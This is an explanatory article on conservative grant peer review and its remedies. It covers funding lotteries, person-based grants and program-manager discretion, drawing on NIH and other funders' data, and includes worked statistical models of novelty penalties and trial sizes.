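# Funding lotteries, person-based grants and other remedies for conservative peer review

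## How grant panels choose and why they are called conservative

Governments and foundations award much of their research money through grant peer review. Scientists submit proposals, the funder asks other scientists in the field to judge them, and the proposals rated best get funded. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, built its version in the late 1940s, and agencies around the world copied it. The most common complaint about grant peer review is that it is conservative, meaning that reviewers rate an unconventional proposal lower than a conventional one of equal merit, so sound new work goes unfunded.

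Funders have tried four remedies for conservative peer review. Some choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. Some fund a chosen researcher, who is then free to change the work. Others let a staff member pick projects without following the reviewers' ranking, or let one reviewer have a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel disagrees. How much any of these can help depends on what goes wrong in an ordinary panel, and critics tend to treat two different faults as one.

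### From proposal to funding line

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the agency reviews applications for an R01, its standard grant for a specified project. The agency sends each application to a panel of scientists, known as a study section. At least three members each write a critique and give the proposal a preliminary score for its likely overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Many other funders get these first reviews from outside experts who do not sit on the panel.

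The preliminary scores determine whether the panel discusses the proposal. As a rule of thumb, NIH panels discuss the better-scoring half. According to DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, panels have discussed only the top third in the last three rounds. After the discussion, every voting member scores the proposal, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the scores. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, gives the example of a panel mean of 1.34, which NIH rounds to 1.3, multiplies by ten and reports as 13. On a panel of twenty, one member who moves from a 2 to a 6 therefore worsens the reported score by two points. For R01s, NIH then converts the score into a percentile, its rank among the scores that the same study section gave over several rounds.

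Discussion changes relatively few panel verdicts, according to studies reviewed in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026). In one large set of panels, discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often down than up. In another study, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it.

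*NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes a system in which NIH's institutes funded proposals in order of score until the budget ran out, and generally considered only the score. The cutoff is the funding line, which NIH calls the payline. DrugMonkey reports that in fiscal year 2025 overall success rates fell from about 20% to about 13%, and the percentile down to which NIH funded virtually every proposal dropped from about the 9th to the 4th.

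NIH has since loosened the link between score and award. About half of its institutes used to set paylines, according to NIH (2025), and from the January 2026 round none may rely on them. Institute directors now weigh the review alongside the agency's mission, career stage, geographic balance and cost (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026, *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*). In August 2026 NIH also proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, even to its own program staff, and to report three broad categories instead. One reason it gave was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". It took comments until October 13. The research below mostly concerns the older system, in which a proposal's rank nearly determined whether it was funded.

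### Noise

A proposal may just miss the funding line because of noise, meaning that another set of equally competent reviewers would have scored it a little better.

Graves and colleagues (2011) measured how much funding decisions at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council depended on which reviewers scored a proposal. The council received 2,705 proposals in 2009. According to LabOnline's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, 45 panels of seven to 13 members scored them, and each proposal's result was the average of its panel members' scores. Graves and colleagues used the spread of those scores to simulate other draws of reviewers and see which proposals would still have been funded. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, 59% missed out in at least some of the simulations. Only 9% of all proposals were funded in every simulation.

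In that figure, "sometimes" covers a proposal that lost in a few simulated draws as well as one that lost in half of them, so the result does not mean that 59% of the awards were arbitrary. The panels were fairly firm about what to leave out, since 61% of the proposals won in none of the draws. Chance affected the outcome for a middle band of 29%, which held more proposals than the council could pay for.

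The method has a second limit, which matters more for the charge that panels are conservative. A simulation that redraws scores from the same panel can detect only disagreement within that panel. If every member marks unconventional work down by the same amount, every simulated panel does too, and the result looks stable.

### Shared bias

The second fault, then, is a markdown that most reviewers have in common. A simple model shows why it behaves differently from noise. Write the score that reviewer *j* gives proposal *i*, on a scale where higher is better, as

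$$s_{ij} = q_i - b\,u_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the proposal's merit, $u_i$ is 1 if it is unconventional and 0 if not, $b$ is the novelty penalty, and $e_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own error. Averaging over $n$ independent reviewers shrinks the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The penalty $b$ stays exactly as large as it was.

Put in some invented numbers. Two proposals have equal merit, one of them is unconventional, reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of one point, and the shared penalty is half a point. With four reviewers each, the unconventional proposal still comes out ahead about 24% of the time, by luck. With 16 reviewers it does so about 8% of the time, and with 100 almost never. A funder that enlarges its panels to make them more reliable will, if the penalty is real, turn down unconventional work more reliably as well. (How many reviewers it takes to get stable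 agreement is a separate matter, which belongs with reviewer disagreement.)

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell the best-known story of reviewers marking down a project they thought unlikely to work. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but unanimously opposed the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the inserted DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop that project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. Four years later the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Since the original reviewers were unanimous, a different group would probably have reached the same verdict. The story doesn't show that they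 were wrong to be doubtful, because people rarely collect stories about long shots that failed as predicted.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a leading US research university, randomly assigning proposals to reviewers to produce 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They measured novelty by how far a proposal combined medical subject headings, the standard index terms for biomedical papers, in pairs that were new to the literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own expertise, which suggests that specialists judge work in their own area more harshly. (Wang's review reports this second result backwards, as lower scores for proposals far from the reviewer's expertise.) Because reviewers could not choose their topics, the expertise result is unlikely to reflect who reviewed what. The novelty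 result is a little weaker, because the experiment could not randomize novelty and novel proposals may also differ in quality.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied actual NIH decisions instead of running an experiment. They examined which of 103,164 funding cycles of R01-type grants from 1980 to 2015 were renewed for a further cycle, and found that 45.2% were. They had no access to proposals or scores, so they used four measures to infer how risky each line of work was from the papers that the earlier cycle produced. The last column of the table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after controls for the investigator, the institution, the study section and the year.

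| Measure of risk | What Azoulay and Greenblatt computed | Renewal rate, riskiest against safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of topic pairs new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
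| Standing out | Share of topic pairs that no other grantee in the same study section and year proposed | 4.0 points lower |

The result is stronger because it holds across four rather different measures. It also has weaknesses, most of which Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge. The findings are correlational, and some investigators never applied for renewal, although the data suggest that most did. The sample includes only proposals that had already won funding once, so the penalty could well be larger among first-time applicants. And when a grant yielded one famous paper and several ignored ones, a panel may judge it mainly by the ignored ones.

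A penalty on risk could also be sensible, since risky projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think this penalty is too large. It was larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least, and on two of the four measures it was larger in novel areas, where there is most to learn. They also use a test from the economics of discrimination. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky work that meets it should do better afterwards. Among renewed grants, riskier ones did produce papers that patents cited more often. But for the extreme-outcomes measure, the relationship reversed once they controlled for the first cycle's productivity. The test also strictly applies to grants that only just met the standard, and the comparison does not isolate those grants.

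In the same paper, however, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty, measured much as Boudreau and colleagues had measured it, was associated with *higher* renewal rates, by about as much as risk was associated with lower ones. They conclude that novelty and risk are different things. Timing may partly explain the finding, since Boudreau's reviewers judged ideas that nobody had yet carried out, while a renewal panel looks at novel work that already has publications behind it. Study sections are known for wanting this kind of reassurance. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso write that it is not unusual for an applicant to have finished two of a grant's three aims before applying.

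### The case for the reviewers

Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and scored each one's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, and reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. This is evidence against any general claim that scientists dislike new ideas. It is weaker evidence about grants, because a manuscript reports finished work, and authors may never have submitted the unconventional projects that failed.

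The more direct defence of grant panels is that their scores help predict how productive a grant will be. Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, past grants, career stage and institution, so that scores would not predict success merely because panels recognized famous people. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentiles) still predicted 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relation was steepest among the very best scores. Among the roughly 1% of grants that NIH funded despite a percentile worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations, presumably because program staff had picked those exceptions with care.

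*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed much the same data, using the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, the range where funding decisions now fall. It found the scores a poor guide to which grants would be productive. The two results are compatible, because a modest average relationship between scores and productivity is easy to detect across a hundred thousand grants but can still be of little use for choosing between two particular proposals. Both analyses cover only funded grants, since only those have outcomes to count, and both rely on citations and publications, which are imperfect measures.

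Li and Agha's result is a good reason to keep using reviewers' judgments, but it does not rule out conservatism. Scores could track later impact on average even if every unconventional proposal were scored half a point too low. Detecting such a penalty requires comparing conventional and unconventional work of equal merit, so the argument relies heavily on the Boudreau experiment, even though it is small next to the NIH data.

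Panels can also disfavour new ideas without any reviewer being biased against them. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel proposals are less likely to get uniformly high ratings, and that a funder that ranks by the simple average will tend to pass them over. The individual scores already contain information that might correct this.

The four remedies address different parts of this problem. Partial randomization, a draw among proposals that have passed review, mainly addresses noise, because it stops funders from treating tiny differences in mean panel scores near the funding line as differences in merit. Person-based grants are meant to avoid panels' shared tendency to mark down unconventional work, since researchers who are free to change their work don't need a panel's approval for each unconventional step. Letting a program manager choose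 is also meant to avoid this shared bias, but it works only if the manager doesn't have the same bias. The golden ticket is for proposals that most of a panel marks down and one member rates highly, in the hope that the lone high score is informative rather than noise.

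## Deciding what would count as success

Each of the four remedies moves money from some proposals to others. If a funder with 20 awards to give sets five aside for a lottery, five proposals that reviewers ranked higher lose funding. To claim that the lottery saved good unconventional work, the funder has to show that its old procedure would have rejected the five new projects and that they were unconventional on a measure it chose before seeing any results. It also has to show that they turned out better than the five they displaced, which are easy to forget because nobody carried them out.

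Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, borrow a checklist from clinical trials. Before an evaluation starts, the funder should decide which population it wants to learn about, which two procedures it will compare, which outcome it will measure, and which number will summarize the difference. It should also decide how to treat events that complicate the comparison, such as a rejected applicant getting the money from another funder. The outcome is the hardest choice, and evaluations tend to mix up five different ones.

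### Five outcomes

Stafford and colleagues illustrate how much the choice matters with a call that attracts 100 proposals and funds 10. Each proposal has three investigators and four reviews.

| Outcome | What the funder would measure | Observations from one call |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' approval | Survey answers on whether the procedure is acceptable | 300 applicants |
| Cost | Time that people spend writing, reviewing and deliberating | 400 reviews, for the reviewers' share |
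| Diversity of winners | Gender, ethnicity, institution or field of the people funded | 10 awards |
| Novelty of the funded portfolio | Ratings of how unusual each proposal is | 100 proposals, 10 of them funded |
| Later results | Papers, citations, patents, patients treated | 10 awards |

Approval matters because scientists may stop applying to a scheme that they think is unfair. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of applicants to a New Zealand lottery scheme, found more support for the lottery among those who had won money from it. Approval also depends on the type of grant. In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report that 63% of the applicants accepted a partial lottery for exploratory grants, but only 40% did for other kinds.

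The time spent on applications and review is easier to measure, provided the funder specifies whose time it means. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If one proposal in five succeeds, lead investigators spend 580 hours for every award. A partial lottery can save panel members much of the time they would spend ranking strong proposals, but in pilot studies applicants took just as long to write their proposals. A faster procedure may also still turn down the same unconventional work.

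Stafford and colleagues measure diversity by checking whether each demographic group's share of the awards matches its share of the applications. A draw tends to produce that match among the proposals in the pool, since all of them have the same chance. It does not correct bias in the review that decided which proposals entered the pool. A funder can also reach a perfect match without funding any unconventional ideas.

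The novelty of the portfolio relates more directly to the complaint that peer review is conservative. A funder can also measure it early, for instance by counting new pairs of subject headings, as Boudreau and colleagues did. But novelty rises just as much when the extra unconventional proposals are bad, so a funder could raise it by ignoring merit.

Critics of conservative panels ultimately care about later results, which take longest to appear. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-tested way to evaluate the long-term benefits of curiosity-driven research. Their example is work on mRNA vaccines for cancer, which the European Research Council funded years before scientists adapted it to Covid-19. An evaluation that ended before the pandemic would have missed that benefit.

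### Citations and correctness

Most studies of later results count citations, because databases make them easy to collect for almost every paper. A citation shows that another author found a paper useful for something, so citation counts measure attention. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) argues that authors choose references largely to persuade their readers, and that studies reporting large, statistically significant effects therefore collect more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. If this is right, a funder that judges its portfolio by citations will reward striking results whether or not they hold up.

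*Pandora's Box* describes an analysis of three large projects that repeated published studies in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose findings failed to replicate were cited more than papers whose findings held up, and the gap did not change after the projects published their results.

Some evidence suggests that citations do track correctness. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate went with an average 14% drop in citations, which is modest for a paper whose main finding may be wrong. In systems biology, where scientists can check a published model by running it again, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020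 received about 30% more citations than the others. Citations seem to track correctness more closely in some fields than in others, so a funder shouldn't assume that they do in any given field.

Checking directly whether a finding is correct is slow, and often nobody has done it. Of 89 highly cited clinical studies in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, only 24 had a replication good enough to compare. Even when replications exist, someone has to decide what counts as a successful one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions of success to its replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

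Whether a selection committee seems to have chosen well can also depend on the measure used. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compared accepted and rejected applicants at two European funders, and the committees' decisions looked valid by some criteria but not by others.

### The missing outcomes

Even a perfect measure of results would be incomplete, because funders mostly see results only for the work they fund. Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of its peer review, examined 39,337 applications for new R01 grants from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of those had scored at the 30th percentile or better. The other 32,507 applications received no award, so they produced no results to compare with their scores.

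Cutting off the range in this way weakens any correlation between scores and results, because the remaining candidates are more alike. Lindner and Nakamura take an example from Robert Thorndike, who designed a test to predict which applicants would complete pilot training. The test's correlation with success was 0.64 overall but only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. (If test scores and success had both followed a bell curve, the cut alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.34, so the example is somewhat extreme.) *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* covered only grants at the 20th percentile or better. Scores that separate those grants poorly might still separate a 10th-percentile proposal from a 60th-percentile one.

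If the few grants that NIH funds despite poor scores do well, that doesn't show that unfunded applications with similar scores would have done well too. About 15% of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would have lost on score alone, but NIH's institutes picked these deliberately and negotiated changes to many of them. The worse the score, the more the institutes cut the budget and shortened the project.

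The bigger problem in testing the charge of conservatism is that false rejections stay invisible. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between review scores and later citations across 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications. If 2% of the 1,836 rejected applications, or about 37, would have produced an outstanding result, the correlation among the funded projects would be the same as if none would have.

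According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would require a funder to choose projects at random from across the whole range of scores, let them run without the improvements that reviewers had suggested, and judge them by measures that reward valid findings. The funder would have to pay for many projects that reviewers thought were flawed. Researchers have found cheaper ways to recover part of the missing information, but each depends on an assumption.

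### Ways to recover them

A lottery can also serve as a randomized trial. When a funder draws among proposals that have passed review, winners and losers differ only by chance, so the losers show roughly what the winners would have done without the grant. A New Zealand trial with 88 researchers works this way. The comparison is reliable only if someone tracks the losers as carefully as the winners and few losers find equivalent money elsewhere.

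Such a trial measures how much a grant helps. To learn whether a draw picks better projects than a panel, a funder has to randomly assign some proposals to a draw and others to a panel, then compare the projects that each one funds. Neither design provides evidence about proposals that reviewers screened out beforehand, which may include the most unconventional ones.

Where a funder uses a cutoff, researchers can compare applicants who fell just short of it (near misses) with those who just cleared it (near hits). This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the two groups differ in little except whether they got the money. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 623 near misses with 561 near hits among junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers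 were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, against 13.3% for the near hits, although the near misses received on average $0.29 million less NIH money each. Wang and colleagues concluded that an early setback seems to improve the people who persevere.

But the comparison covered only people who stayed active at NIH, and by their own estimate a near miss raised the chance of leaving for good by about 12.6 percentage points. They tried to correct for this by discarding weaker near hits until dropout was equal in both groups, and a gap remained. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) later repeated the analysis on more than 100,000 applications to six funders. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* attributes the near misses' advantage mainly to who applies again, since rejected applicants are more likely to return if their work has gone well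 in the meantime. In the public reviews of the underlying paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one reviewer wrote that a single funder seemed to drive the effect.

Near-miss comparisons are also of limited use for studying unconventional work. Rachel Heyard wrote in her referee report on Stafford and colleagues' paper that the estimates hold only for applications around the threshold. A project like Capecchi's gene-targeting work, which every reviewer opposed, would not have come anywhere near the threshold if he had submitted it alone.

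Matching covers a wider range of applicants but needs a stronger assumption. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, weighted successful and unsuccessful applicants by a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given record would win. It found no significant difference in papers or citations, although winners went on to raise considerably more research income. The method assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the results. They seldom describe how good or strange the idea was, which is what matters when reviewers like the applicant but reject the idea.

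The last approach is to look at the rejected work. At the Dutch research council for the economic and social sciences, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, found that the best rejected applicants had stronger publication and citation records than the people who won grants. But this compares only the best of the rejected applicants with all of the winners. As *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* points out, a committee with few grants to give must turn down many applicants with good records. Past records also don't show what the rejected proposals would have produced.

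Rejected papers are easier to follow than rejected grant proposals, because the work already exists and often appears elsewhere. Wang (not the Wang of the near-miss study) studied rejected conference papers and could verify later citations for 69.8% of the eligible ones, and his estimates cover only those. A rejected proposal may never become a project, or another funder may support a changed version. If evaluators count an abandoned project as one that yielded nothing, the rejection will seem justified, even though it may be why the project was abandoned.

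### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose a funder picks an outcome close to its purpose, the share of projects that yield a paper among the most-cited 1% in its field. Suppose also that 1% of the projects its panel chooses do so, and that it hopes a new procedure will raise this to 2%. The number of funded projects needed in each arm of a trial is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

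where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. Testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96. A power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, makes $z_{\beta}$ equal to 0.84. The result is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 projects per arm. The trial would then expect some 23 top papers' worth of successful projects under the panel and 46 under the new procedure.

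Both arms together need about 4,600 awards, roughly 16 months of the new R01s in Lindner and Nakamura's data. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 1% to 1.2%, would take about 43,000 projects per arm. With a more common outcome, about 200 projects per arm are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. But an outcome that one project in ten achieves is a poor proxy for the rare discovery the funder fears it is missing.

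Stafford and colleagues describe a less demanding hypothetical trial in a British programme that funds evaluations of medical treatments. Outside reviewers would rate the applications, and the fundable ones would be randomly assigned to a lottery or to the usual committee. The trial would compare how much the research funded by each route benefited patients. Detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power would take 132 funded projects per arm, or 1,320 applications in total if 20% succeed. At 180 applications a year, making the awards would take 7.3 years. If the research took another ten years to reach patients, the results would arrive around year 17. At the same pace and success rate, the trial of top-1% papers would take almost 130 years to enrol enough applications.

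Stafford and colleagues put the running cost at perhaps £1 million, because the funder would have spent the grant money anyway, so the main obstacles are numbers and time. They conclude that a randomized trial is more practical for outcomes that appear early and in large numbers in each call, such as how long decisions take. To study later results, funders would have to pool their calls, and the team regards fundamental breakthroughs as one of the least practical targets. They also doubt that another five years of small pilots would produce convincing evidence. Merle Jacob, another of their referees, objected that few real funding situations involve several funders, so the results of a pooled trial would be useful in few places.

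For some outcomes, a funder can avoid the wait by running what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, in which it keeps its usual panel and simulates a lottery. If the panel funds 10 of 100 fundable proposals, a computer can calculate the range of portfolios that a draw from the same 100 could have produced, and the funder can compare their diversity or novelty with that of the panel's choice. The comparison assumes that the same people would have submitted the same proposals if they had known about a lottery. It can't cover later results, because nobody carries out the projects that only the simulated draw would have funded.

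## Designing a lottery

A funder designing a lottery has to decide whether to hold the draw before or after review, which proposals to enter, whether to fund the best ones without a draw, and whether to give every entry the same chance. These choices determine how much time the lottery saves and how well unconventional proposals do.

### Four choices

In a lottery-first scheme, applicants register or send a short outline, the funder picks some of them at random, and only those write full proposals for reviewers to judge. One German funding line has tried this. It is the only one of the usual arrangements that saves applicants much writing. If one proposal in five succeeds, removing half the applicants by lottery before they start writing would cut the time lead investigators spend per award from 580 hours to 290, plus the time for the outlines. The drawback is that reviewers never see full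 proposals for the ideas the lottery removed, however good they were.

Holding the lottery after review mainly saves panel time. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies research funding, reports that panellists spend less time on proposals around the funding line because they can "agree to disagree" and leave the outcome to chance (quoted in Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*).

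The widest possible draw includes every proposal. Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, defends this, though he notes that most supporters of lotteries want experts to remove the weakest proposals first. Funders can instead set a minimum quality and draw among the proposals above it. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, list the European Research Council, the British Academy, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have done so. The narrowest draw is the tie-break lottery, which the Swiss National Science Foundation uses for proposals that its panels cannot separate at the funding line.

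Letting the best proposals skip the draw makes sense if reviewers can recognize them. Li and Agha's study of NIH grants offers slight evidence that they can, since scores tracked later output most closely among the very best-scored grants. It can be unclear whether a funder's scheme works this way. Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 paper describes several schemes as a draw among all proposals above a threshold, while their 2026 paper cites some of the same funders for a three-tier design, in which the top tier is funded outright, the middle tier enters the draw and the bottom tier is rejected. Comparing schemes therefore requires checking each funder's own rules.

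Most funders give every proposal in the draw the same chance, which is easy to explain and to carry out in public (the Swiss foundation has drawn names from a glass jar). Giving higher-scoring proposals better odds keeps more of the reviewers' information and avoids a sharp drop in a proposal's chances at the edge of the pool, but the funder then has to justify the formula it uses to set the odds.

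### The case for chance

The best-known American proposal came from two microbiologists, Fang and Casadevall (2016). In *Research Funding*, they suggested that NIH's reviewers should only identify which applications have merit, and that a lottery should choose among those. Their main premise is that reviewers cannot rank good applications against each other. They support this partly with their own 2016 reanalysis of NIH percentile scores. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who showed that experts forecast badly and overrate their ability to do so.

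Fang and Casadevall argued that a falling funding line makes reviewer bias matter more. When NIH designed its system, it could fund more than half of applications, so one hostile reviewer seldom mattered. By 2016 the line was near 10% at some institutes, and a single bad score could keep a proposal from being funded. They cited a statistical model of 18,959 R01 proposals and 14,041 reviewers, which estimated that reviewer bias affected about 25% of funding decisions. A lottery among meritorious proposals would reduce the power of individual reviewers, and Fang and Casadevall expected the winners to become more diverse in seniority, race and gender.

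Fang and Casadevall also compare grant panels with fund managers. In one study of 2,862 investment funds, only two stayed in the top quarter for five successive years, when chance alone would leave about three. They argue that if managers cannot beat an index fund, panels may do no better than a draw. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a share price reflects most of what investors know, while a proposal has no price. Li and Agha also found that reviewers' scores partly predict later results. Fang and Casadevall's argument about cost is limited too. NIH's review centre spent $110 million a year to have some 24,000 scientists review about 75,000 applications, but a lottery that kept the study sections would save only the effort of fine ranking.

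Philosophers of science reached the idea by a different route, thinking more about the whole scientific community than about fairness to applicants. If panels prefer work close to what they already know, researchers crowd into the same areas and leave others unexplored. Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, points out that the idea emerged independently in several academic fields, and that three early schemes, two in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation, used a draw specifically to encourage novel ideas.

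Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, used a computer simulation that treats science as a landscape, where each location is a possible line of research and its height is the significance of what researchers would find there. Funding that included random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. The advantage depended on the landscape's size, so the result does not carry over to every field, and nobody knows how large a real field's landscape is. *Mavericks and Lotteries* identifies competing arguments that still need more analysis or data. Barnett (2016), replying to Fang and Casadevall in *Funding by lottery*, remarked that lotteries could provide some of that data because a draw is close to ideal for studying what funding achieves.

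### What a draw does for novel proposals

Most of these schemes keep a review stage. If reviewers mark down unconventional work, this stage can remove it before the draw. How much this matters depends on the size of the novelty penalty and the width of the pool.

Suppose scores across all proposals follow a standard normal distribution, with higher scores better, and the funder can pay for 20% of proposals. A good conventional proposal has an expected score one standard deviation above the average. An equally good novel proposal has an expected score only half a standard deviation above the average, because of the penalty. Either proposal's actual score varies around its expected score with a standard deviation of 1, depending on which reviewers it happens to get.

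With a strict cut, the funding line lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average. With a draw among the top half, a proposal must score above average and then win a draw in which 40% succeed. For a proposal with expected score $m$, the chances are

$$P_{\text{cut}} = \Phi(m - 0.84), \qquad P_{\text{draw}} = 0.4\,\Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table gives the results for these two procedures and three others with the same number of awards.

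| Procedure | Good conventional proposals that win | Equally good novel proposals that win |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut at the top 20% | 56% | 37% |
| Top 10% win outright, half of the next 20% win by draw | 54% | 35% |
| Lottery-first: half may apply, reviewers fund the best 40% of those | 39% | 30% |
| Draw among the top half | 34% | 28% |
| Draw among all proposals | 20% | 20% |

A good novel proposal has about two-thirds of its conventional rival's chance of funding under the strict cut, and about four-fifths under a draw among the top half. But the draw funds fewer good novel proposals, 28 in a hundred instead of 37, because three in five of its awards go to proposals between the 50th and 80th percentiles, which the strict cut would have rejected.

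Removing the penalty from the screen would not fully solve this. If reviewers checked only for soundness, without bias, good novel proposals would win as often as the conventional ones, at 34%. That is still below the 37% rate at which good novel proposals won under a biased strict cut.

In this model, a draw raises a novel proposal's chance only if the penalty for novelty pushes its expected score below the pool average. At the average, the cut and the draw both give it a 20% chance. A penalty of 1.5 standard deviations would put our good novel proposal half a standard deviation below average, where its chance is 9% under the cut and 12% under the draw. The draw would help an outstanding proposal, two standard deviations above average on merit, only if the penalty exceeded two standard deviations.

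This break-even point assumes, in the cut's favour, that luck makes one proposal's score vary as much as scores vary across the whole pool. If luck had a standard deviation of 0.7, the break-even point would be nearly half a standard deviation above the average, and the good novel proposal would have about the same chance under the cut (31%) as under the draw (30%). The model also assumes that researchers would submit the same proposals under either system. Researchers who believe that a lottery gives unusual ideas a better chance might submit more of them, which could matter more than anything in the table.

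### The Swiss ranking

A funder that prefers a tie-break lottery has to decide which proposals count as tied. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical method for doing this, using panel members' scores from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).

1. A model splits each score into the proposal's underlying quality, the assessor's tendency to be strict or generous, and random error. A low score from someone who scores everyone low then counts for less.
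2. The model gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal, and from these the probability that any one proposal is better than any other.
3. Each proposal gets an expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good.
4. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
5. Each rank also has a 50% credible interval, a range that contains the true rank with 50% probability according to the model. Proposals whose whole interval is better than the line win, those whose whole interval is worse lose, and the rest enter an equal-chance draw for the remaining awards.

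As an invented example of the third step, suppose proposal A is better than B with probability 0.7 and better than C with probability 0.9. Its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. If B is better than C with probability 0.8, B's expected rank is 1.9 and C's is 2.7. Unlike a plain ranking of 1, 2, 3, these expected ranks show that A and B are close and C is well behind.

The resulting draws are small. Heyard and colleagues applied the method to a February 2020 call for junior fellowships, in which five panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. Eight proposals would have entered a draw, with four competing for two awards in the medicine panel and four for two in the science and engineering panel. In the other three panels, no proposal overlapped the line, so the ranking alone decided the awards. The number of proposals in a draw depends on the width of the interval. Heyard and colleagues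 call their 50% interval "a political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would put many more proposals in the pool.

They also ran 500 simulations in which a panel of ten scored 50 proposals with a known true order. The recommended version of the model had a mean squared error in rank of 3.7, against 4.3 for simple averages, so its ranks were typically off by 1.9 places instead of 2.1. The improvement is small and applies only to the ranking, since the simulations did not test the draw.

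The method corrects for an assessor who is strict with everyone, but if all the assessors mark down novel proposals, it counts those proposals as lower in quality.

### MERIT

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) prove that a funder who fully trusts a model like the Swiss one never needs a draw to maximize its expected results. The expected value of a draw is an average over the portfolios it might pick, so it cannot exceed the expected value of the best portfolio, which the funder could choose directly. If several portfolios tie for best, drawing among them does not lower the expected value. The case for randomizing on quality grounds therefore has to start from a funder who does not fully trust the model's probabilities.

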